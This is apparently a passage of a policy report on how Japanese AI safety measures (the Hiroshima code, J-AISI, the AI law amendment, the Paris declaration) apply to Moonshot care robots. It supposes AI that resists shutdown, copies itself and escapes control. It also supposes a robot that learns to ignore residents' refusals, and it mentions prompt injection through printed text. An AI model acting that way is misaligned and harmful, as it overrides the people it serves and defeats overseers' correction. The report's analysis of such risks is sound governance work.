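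Yamakawa, a director of the same network, is more pessimistic about control. In *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* (2024), he called for a research field that starts from the premise that humanity can't control superintelligence as it wishes, though he allowed that someone might find a way to control it or that humanity might decide not to build it. A year later he launched *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (2025), whose supporters endorse a future in which people and AI flourish together and protect each other. The accompanying text contrasts this vision with the "guardrails" and "alignment" of Western debate, which may stop working as AI becomes more general and autonomous.

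At the July 2025 event Yamakawa set out four proposals:

- to guide AI towards forming ethics of its own that favour humanity;
- to have AI systems watch for and restrain rogue ones, like an immune system;
- to agree an international framework for people and AI to defend each other;
- to build decentralised human organisations that AI trusts, which would help to manage a transition from human government to joint government and finally to government by AI.

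Goal 3's planners want robots to live with people because robots will be useful. Yamakawa's symbiosis is also *kyōsei*, but he wants AI to live with people because he doubts that people will remain in charge.

One reader of the manifesto objected that equal coexistence with superintelligence would require solving the alignment or control problem first. Another replied that the manifesto implies more work on those problems and also prepares for a world in which control fails. The objection is strong against Yamakawa's first proposal. *Emergent Machine Ethics*, which develops the idea, argues that humanity's long-term survival depends on whether superintelligence forms cooperative ethics, and it aims to guide that process, which is alignment in the broad sense under a different name.

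The disagreement doesn't divide researchers by country. The American AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy was one of the first to sign the manifesto. Outside Japan, *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes building ideas such as mindfulness and "boundless care" into AI so that it might "co-evolve with us". A Chinese proposal, *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025), would give AI a sense of self and empathy rather than rely only on external supervision. *Positive Alignment* (2026) questions the common assumption that people can fully specify and control the systems they build, and treats how to balance constraint and freedom as an open problem.

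Some people work on both the Moonshot Program and alignment. Ryota Kanai, a co-founder of the AI Alignment Network, helped organise the 2023 conference through his company Araya. He also leads a project under Goal 1, and in *Liberation from Biological Limitations via Physical, Cognitive and Perceptual Augmentation* he describes avatars that people would control with brain signals. Another link is Tadahiro Taniguchi, a roboticist at Kyoto University who signed the manifesto early. *Collective Predictive Coding as Model of Science* (2024), which he co-wrote, acknowledges both a Moonshot grant and the AI Alignment Network. It gives the grant's number but not its goal.

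That paper's subject is close to Goal 3's robot scientist. Taniguchi and his co-authors treat the arrival of AI scientists as a case of the alignment problem. AI that sees the world differently from people could correct human biases, but if it differs too much, people and AI will rarely accept each other's proposals, and science will slow down.

*Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (2025) tests a small part of this theory. A person and a computer each saw only some features of the same objects and proposed names for the objects to each other over 200 exchanges. In one group, the computer was more likely to accept a name that fitted its own observations. In the second it accepted every name, and in the third it rejected every name. The researchers analysed data from 69 participants and scored the computer's final names from 0 to 1 by how closely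 they matched the names that both sets of observations together would support. The computer that used its observations to judge names scored 0.765, the one that always accepted scored 0.717, and the one that always rejected scored 0.468.

The difference between the first two scores wasn't statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that a computer with its own judgement did better than one that deferred to the person. The researchers also state that it doesn't establish alignment of values or goals. In their game neither side can overrule the other, which is reasonable for naming objects, but someone who wants a robot to stop dressing them needs to be able to overrule it.

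## What do the Hiroshima AI Process and Japan's AI Safety Institute add?

Outside the Moonshot Program, Japan has paid more attention to people losing control of AI. It used its G7 presidency in 2023 to start the Hiroshima AI Process, founded the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) in February 2024 and passed an AI law in 2025. In November 2026 the government outlined penalties for AI companies that defy it over safety. These measures address some dangers that Goal 3's targets leave out, but they are meant mainly for companies that offer advanced AI models, so a university laboratory building a humanoid has hardly any duties under them.

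### The Hiroshima code of conduct

The G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in May 2023. That October they published eleven guiding principles and the longer *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023), which turns the principles into actions. Both are for organisations, including companies, universities and public bodies, that develop the most advanced AI, such as foundation models. The code is voluntary, and the G7 left each government free to regulate in its own way. In December the G7 extended the principles, where relevant, to everyone who works with advanced AI, and added a twelfth on responsible use.

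Under the first action, developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, using methods such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The listed risks include help with making weapons, offensive cyber abilities, bias, disinformation, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The list also includes health and safety risks, such as the capacity to control physical systems.

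The clause on copying is the part of the code that most closely addresses loss of control. An operator who shuts down one copy of a model may not know about the others, and a model that trains another may pass on its faults. Goal 3's targets include nothing similar, although Kawaharazuka plans for robots to pass skills to one another, which is a form of one machine training another.

The G7 presumably had in mind a model that copies itself or trains others without permission, whereas Kawaharazuka's robots would share skills because engineers had arranged it. The code doesn't forbid either practice. A laboratory could follow it and still let robots teach each other, as long as it first examined what else might spread along with the skill, which Goal 3's targets don't require.

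The clause on physical systems is just as relevant, since a model that moves a humanoid's arms controls a physical system. The code could therefore apply to anyone who trains such a model, if the model counts as one of the "most advanced". The G7 set no technical threshold for "most advanced".

Since early 2025, developers have been able to fill in a questionnaire about how they apply the code. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes their answers. The topics include risk evaluation, security, governance and incidents. Because developers describe their own practices, the answers are better evidence of what they have promised than of how their models behave.

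### What J-AISI does and tests

In slides from July 2026, the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI, 2026) describes its founding as a step that followed the Hiroshima AI Process. Its secretariat is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies and five technical organisations take part. The Cabinet Office leads the council that reviews government policy on AI safety. Akiko Murakami, J-AISI's executive director and a data executive at the insurance group Sompo, chairs a steering committee for the institute's projects.

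J-AISI studies risks, develops evaluation methods, helps write standards and works with similar institutes abroad. It can't order a company to hand over a model or withdraw a product. According to its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), J-AISI had about 30 staff in March 2026, some part-time, compared with about 200 at its British counterpart and about 60 each at the American institute and the EU's AI Office. J-AISI says hiring is difficult partly because of restrictions on the treatment of civil servants. It also describes itself as a "virtual organization" whose members have different rules for handling information, which slows it down.

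Its definition of AI safety includes fairness, privacy, security and transparency, as well as reducing physical, psychological and economic risks. If a robot gently dressed a nursing-home resident who had refused, that would count as a safety problem because the harm is psychological.

J-AISI's guides for testers are narrower. The *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* deals with systems built on large language models. It tells developers to check for problems such as toxic output, misinformation, unfairness, leaks of private data, weak security and unreliable behaviour. J-AISI expanded it in March 2025 to cover models that also handle images and other kinds of data. The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* explains how to test a system from an attacker's point of view, for example by hiding instructions in text that the system will read.

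Some of this would be useful for robots. For example, a red team could test whether a humanoid that takes instructions through a language model obeys a malicious sentence printed on a poster. But the guides are mainly about harmful output and hostile users. They offer much less help in finding out whether a robot has learned to ignore people's refusals, since nobody is attacking the robot and everything it says may be polite.

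J-AISI has begun work on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It belongs to an international network of similar institutes whose third joint test, reported in July 2025, examined whether agents leaked sensitive information, assisted fraud or could carry out cyberattacks. These are reasonable tests, but an agent could pass all of them and still resist being switched off.

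One of J-AISI's four industry subgroups works on robots. The others work on healthcare, data quality and conformity assessment (checking that a product meets a standard). More than 30 organisations, mostly private companies, have joined the subgroups. According to the status report, the subgroups choose use cases, evaluate them and demonstrate the results. The report doesn't describe the robotics group's tests, but it mentions a promotional video that J-AISI showed at the International Robot Exhibition. The working group's stated aims include promoting the use of AI, so the robotics work is partly an effort to win public acceptance.

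Elsewhere in the report, J-AISI says that agents and "physical AI" (AI built into robots and other machines) may create new safety problems and change how it evaluates systems. It doesn't mention loss of control. Its own planned evaluations focus on the misuse of advanced models and on cyberattacks.

J-AISI may soon be able to do more. The cabinet's AI Basic Plan of 23 December 2025 calls for J-AISI to roughly double its staff immediately, and for technical evaluation of AI models. Four days earlier, a subcommittee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party had gone further. Its urgent proposal to strengthen J-AISI, *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025), called for AI companies around the world to commission J-AISI to evaluate their most advanced models before release. Three months after the cabinet's decision, J-AISI still had about 30 people, and doubling that number would leave it less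 than a third of the size of the British institute.

### Is J-AISI connected to Goal 3?

Neither the status report nor the July 2026 slides mention the Moonshot Program, Goal 3 or JST. They list no joint project or shared staff, and JST is not one of J-AISI's five partner organisations. Both documents are summaries, so they could easily omit a small connection, such as a Goal 3 researcher attending robotics subgroup meetings.

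Goal 3 and J-AISI have parent bodies in common. J-AISI's twelve ministries and agencies include MEXT, which wrote Goal 3's research concept, and the part of the Cabinet Office responsible for science, technology and innovation policy. J-AISI's partner organisations include RIKEN, where Otake led her Goal 3 project. These overlaps would make cooperation easy to arrange, but they don't guarantee that people in the two programs talk to each other.

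The government's annual Integrated Innovation Strategy also covers both J-AISI and Goal 3. In 2024 it designated J-AISI as Japan's central institution for AI safety, but this doesn't give J-AISI a role in supervising Goal 3.

J-AISI's work is closest in subject to the Moonshot Program's in technical standards. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, another of J-AISI's partners, has a project on "human-machine teaming", and a J-AISI subgroup has helped to study how certifiers might assess products in that field. A standard for such teaming could include a rule about who may overrule whom. It could apply to Goal 3's robots, or at least any that companies later sell, even without a formal connection between the two programs.

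### The AI law and the plan for penalties

Parliament passed the AI law in May 2025, and it was fully in force by 1 September. Its main purpose is to promote AI. It lets the government investigate how people develop and use the technology, and then give guidance and advice, but there is no penalty for ignoring them.

This law, like the Cabinet Office's outline of the bill, gives research institutions responsibilities. Universities and research institutes are expected to try to develop AI, spread the results, train specialists and cooperate with government policy. For a Goal 3 laboratory, this mostly encourages work that JST already funds.

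Guidelines under Article 13 of the law are more relevant to safety. In *ＡＩ法に基づく指針骨子（案）の概要*, an outline of the draft, the Cabinet Office expects both research institutions and businesses that use AI to ensure adequate safety, be open with the people affected and manage the risks of AI as a whole. Compliance is voluntary. The government's AI Strategy Council and its study group on AI regulation (AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会) had already recommended, in the summary of their interim report, that state guidelines follow the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 agreement on advanced AI. That agreement can therefore influence Japanese robotics laboratories indirectly, through the guidelines.

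Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* (2026) reports that the government had drafted a revision of the AI Basic Plan by June 2026, six months after adopting it. The government was mainly concerned about what AI could do in cyberattacks, and had models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. The draft called for closer cooperation with foreign governments and AI developers, but it still needed to go through public consultation and get cabinet approval.

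A Cabinet Office working group began to discuss changes to the law itself on 28 October. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026) gives the fullest account of the group's 18 November outline. The working group proposed requiring providers of highly capable AI to take safety measures and report serious harm. The state could demand information, make recommendations and issue orders. J-AISI would get a larger role, though the outline doesn't specify how large.

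A company that neglected safety would be penalized only if it then disregarded the government's demands, not for the neglect itself. The working group wanted at least these penalties because some companies had refused to cooperate with investigations under the current law.

The proposal covers two kinds of danger if they could seriously disrupt society. One is misuse, for example in cyberattacks or in terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The other is AI that behaves in unexpected ways, which could include loss of control. A Kyodo report summarised in IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法：要求企业防范AI失控，违者将受处罚* (2026) gives loss of control as one of the threats behind the bill. According to Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), a government panel outlined the bill on 27 November, and ministers want to finalise it early and then submit it to parliament. Jiji emphasised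 cyberattacks rather than loss of control, and gave no figures for the penalties. Faisal's *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (2026) puts the maximums at 100 million yen and a year in prison.

### Did Japan sign the Paris declaration?

On 9 November, while the working group was preparing its proposals, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi joined by video a French-hosted meeting on AI security. She named cyberattacks and loss of control as new security challenges and called for international cooperation, as Jiji Press reported in *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). She also hopes to host an AI summit in Japan.

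Accounts differ on whether Japan's prime minister signed the meeting's declaration. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported on 11 November that she had not. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), posted on the day of the meeting, supports this because Japan is not among the six governments it lists, but it also describes the list as open to new endorsements and still being updated. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) gave a longer list that added Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone.

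Japan probably signed, shortly after the first list went out, and Ziegler may have relied on that list. The Dutch page is official and more recent than the Canadian one, but it could contain a mistake, since it omits the Japanese company Sakana AI, which the Canadian government had listed.

The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), a declaration published by France's presidency, lists the Hiroshima process among the efforts it builds on. It is more explicit about control than Goal 3's targets are. Its signatories want a common framework for evaluating advanced models, including for risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Developers commit to having fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down their models, even during training and internal use.

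A developer's shutdown mechanism would be of limited use to someone whom a robot is dressing against their will, because that person would have to persuade a company to act. The commitment also covers only operations within the developer's control. If a humanoid relies on a model in a data centre, the developer can cut off access, but the robot would then need a safe way to stop while holding a frail person. If the model runs on a computer inside the robot, the developer may have no way to reach it.

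### What binds a Moonshot project?

None of these measures imposes an enforceable safety duty on a Goal 3 project as such.

| Measure | Whom it mainly addresses | Legal force | Effect on a Goal 3 laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | Developers of the most advanced AI | Voluntary | None unless the laboratory adopts it |
| J-AISI's guides | Developers and providers of AI systems | Voluntary | None unless the laboratory uses them |
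| AI law, 2025, and its guidelines | Government, research institutions, businesses and the public | Law without penalties, voluntary guidelines | The laboratory should try to cooperate, and the state may investigate and advise it |
| Proposed amendment, 2026 | Providers of highly capable AI services | Penalties for defying the state, if parliament agrees | Probably none while the robot remains a research prototype |
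| Paris declaration, 2026 | Governments and developers of advanced models | Political commitment | None directly |

Robot makers remain subject to ordinary law, including product liability, and the working group wants existing laws and guidelines to keep covering most AI risks. Liability law gives manufacturers good reason to prevent injuries. It is less effective when a robot wears down a resident's resistance without injuring them, because the resident may never complain and would struggle to prove what happened.

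The proposed amendment could matter more once companies start selling Goal 3's robots, but the working group's distinction between model providers and their customers would then cause difficulties. If a company builds another firm's AI into its product, the group thinks the original provider should take the safety measures. It advises caution about giving the same duties to a company that merely embeds a model whose safety the law already guarantees. This makes sense for a chatbot on a shop's website, because the shop doesn't know how the model works and the provider can test it before release.

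Ogata's care robot will keep learning in the nursing home, using foundation models that might come from another company. That company can test its model before the robot maker buys it, but it can't test what the robot later learns from residents' refusals. The robot maker is much better placed to notice what it learns, because it can inspect the robot and decide which parts of its behaviour may change after delivery. A maker that retrains a model on its robots' experience is arguably doing more than embedding it, but this is unclear from the outline.

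The group is also considering an exemption for AI that poses little risk by design, such as AI with a single specialised use. A robot that only fastens buttons might qualify, but Kuniyoshi's general-purpose humanoid would be much less likely to. Even without an exemption, the humanoid would come under the new duties only if its AI were capable enough to play a central part in serious harm to society. The government has yet to set that threshold. One ignored refusal in one nursing home would fall well below it, though thousands of robots that had taught each other to ignore refusals might reach it.
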